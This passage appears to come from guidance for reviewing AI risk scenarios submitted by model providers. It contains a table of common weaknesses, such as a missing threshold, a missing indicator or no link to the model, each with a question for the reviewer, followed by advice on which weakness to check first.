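| An invented attacker | Ordinary use would cause the same harm, but the only planned tests are of whether the model refuses bad requests | What happens if nobody means any harm? |
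| A list of worries without a mechanism | The sentences would make as much sense in a different order | Who sees the output, and what do they do next? |
| No threshold | Words like "severe" have no definition, and no test result would delay the release | At what level would you act? |
| No indicator | Two people who disagreed about the scenario would have nothing to measure | What would go up or down if this were happening? |
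| No link to the model | The text would be just as true of a competitor's model or one from five years ago | Which test result would be different for this model? |

The reviewer should start with the last row. If nothing in the scenario depends on the model, the provider may have identified the wrong risk, and adding a threshold or an indicator won't help. A missing threshold is usually easier to fix, because the provider can propose a number and the reviewer can dispute it. Scenarios for small or doubtful risks can be much shorter and may not need numbers, but the provider should still explain how the model's output leads to the harm, even if the scenario is only a paragraph long.
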